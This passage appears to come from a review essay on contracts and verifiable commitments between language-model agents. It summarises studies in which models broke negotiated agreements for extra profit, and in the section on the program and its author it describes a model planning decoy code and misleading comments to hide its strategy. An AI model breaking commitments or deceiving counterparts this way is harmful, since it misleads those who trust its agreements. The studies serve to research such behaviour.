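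In one version, players can promise to pay for each other's later moves but are free to break the promise. The researchers then add contracts, which the players negotiate before the first move:

- A list of squares on which one player will pay for the other. The computer transfers the chips automatically, and a player who has run out of chips to pay with scores zero.
- A similar agreement that stays in ordinary language. A language model reads the negotiation before each move and decides whether the agreement covers it.
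- A promise to hand over some of the points for reaching the corner, which the computer deducts at the end.

The last type can help when only one player needs assistance. Suppose red can finish alone with 70 points, while blue needs one red chip and otherwise gets nothing. Giving up the chip would leave red with 65 points and blue with 75, so red has no reason to agree. But if blue commits to handing over 10 points in return, red finishes with 75 and blue with 65, and both are better off than without the deal.

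Wyse and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each against a copy of itself. The models did poorly on boards where only one player needed help. Contracts could produce more cooperation than ordinary trading did. The contracts that a computer carries out resemble Tennenholtz's programs, because they bind the players without further decisions. But both players sign one document, so they don't need FairBot's ability to cooperate with differently written programs. Wyse and colleagues measured whether both players did better than they would have alone. This is a weaker test than equilibrium, which also requires that neither player could gain by insisting on different terms.

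### Contracts that models can break

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) leaves the models to carry out their own contracts. Models playing a customer and a supplier negotiate a catering agreement, then act on it over several weeks of payments and production. Prices change at random, food spoils and deliveries go missing, so even a supplier who tries to keep the contract may fail.

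To judge the models, Sajja and colleagues treat a contract as a condition on how the game unfolds. The players comply if their strategies together meet the condition with at least a required probability. They then calculate three benchmarks. A complier earns as much as possible while keeping the contract. An exploiter earns as much as possible against a complier, whatever the contract requires. A conditional complier keeps the contract until it sees the other side break it, and from then on protects itself as it would against an exploiter. The conditional complier resembles the punishing strategies of repeated games, since it responds only after the other side may already have gained from cheating.

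When the models faced cooperative partners, they broke their agreements in 16 to 90 per cent of the games, often for extra profit, and they continued to break them when the contracts became easier to keep. Instructions not to cheat, or incentives like those an institution might provide, reduced the rate to between 2.8 and 13.1 per cent, but also significantly reduced the models' earnings. In one highly uncertain setting, only three of nine pairings of models negotiated contracts that benefited both sides.

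The frequent breaches are what the theory predicts when players can read a commitment but nothing makes them keep it. Sajja and colleagues point out that keeping a contract may not be in a player's own interest without repetition, reputation or enforcement. But the two contract studies use different games and models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of enforcement. The lower rates of breach also come from changes to the models' instructions or incentives, and an opponent who reads only the contract may not know about those changes.

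### Whether any of the programs used proofs

No program or contract in these experiments cooperates on the basis of a proof it has checked. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner say one advantage of program games is that people can formally verify the code, but they did not do so themselves. They leave open whether programs written by language models can meet safety requirements that a computer can check.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* replaces proofs with a language model's interpretation of the code. It justifies this with Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. Glass adds that verifying a program written by an adversary is hopeless in practice. These are good reasons not to expect a proof about every opponent, but FairBot does not need one, because it defects when it finds no proof.

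Language models could also find the proofs, so the programs would only have to check them. The models that wrote most of the Lean proofs for Duclaux and colleagues have already proved what short programs would do in matches against each other, but the programs did not use those proofs to choose their actions.

"Proof-carrying code" is code that comes with a proof for the recipient to check before running it. *Proof-Carrying Contracts: Commitments AI Agents Cannot Break* (2026) applies the term to agreements between AI agents. It cites research on proof-checking software and on contracts that language models negotiate for themselves.

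### The program and the model that wrote it

A proof about a submitted program does not extend to the model that wrote it. This makes no difference in Tennenholtz's game, where each player submits one program and cannot intervene afterwards. But in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's repeated games, the model can replace its program after each round.

One of their Coin Game runs shows how much of a model's plan its program can leave out. In the ninth round, a model given the deceptive instruction noticed that its opponent always followed a simple rule for choosing which coin to chase. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply. To hide this ability, it would use misleading comments, a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and pieces copied from the opponent's code to make the program look "harmless and familiar". The instruction had asked for such a plan and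 told the model to keep it out of the code.

The finished program contains neither the decoy nor the comments. It predicts the opponent's move in a short loop, and a careful reader who knows Python could have worked out how it would play. But nothing in the code shows that its author wanted to mislead the opponent, and the opponent never saw the written plan. A proof about the program could have covered every move in that round without showing anything about the program the model would submit in the tenth round.

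The same gap exists in the contract studies. In the board game, a contract controls particular payments, while the model still decides where to move and what else to trade. In the catering game, the model decides everything after signing. An opponent who needs to know what the model will do outside the contract has to test the model or examine its weights.

Often even that is impossible. Duclaux and colleagues note that agents may know only that they come from the same company or model family. In their experiments, short programs cooperated more as they learned more about each other. The researchers expect advanced language models to do the same but have not tested this.
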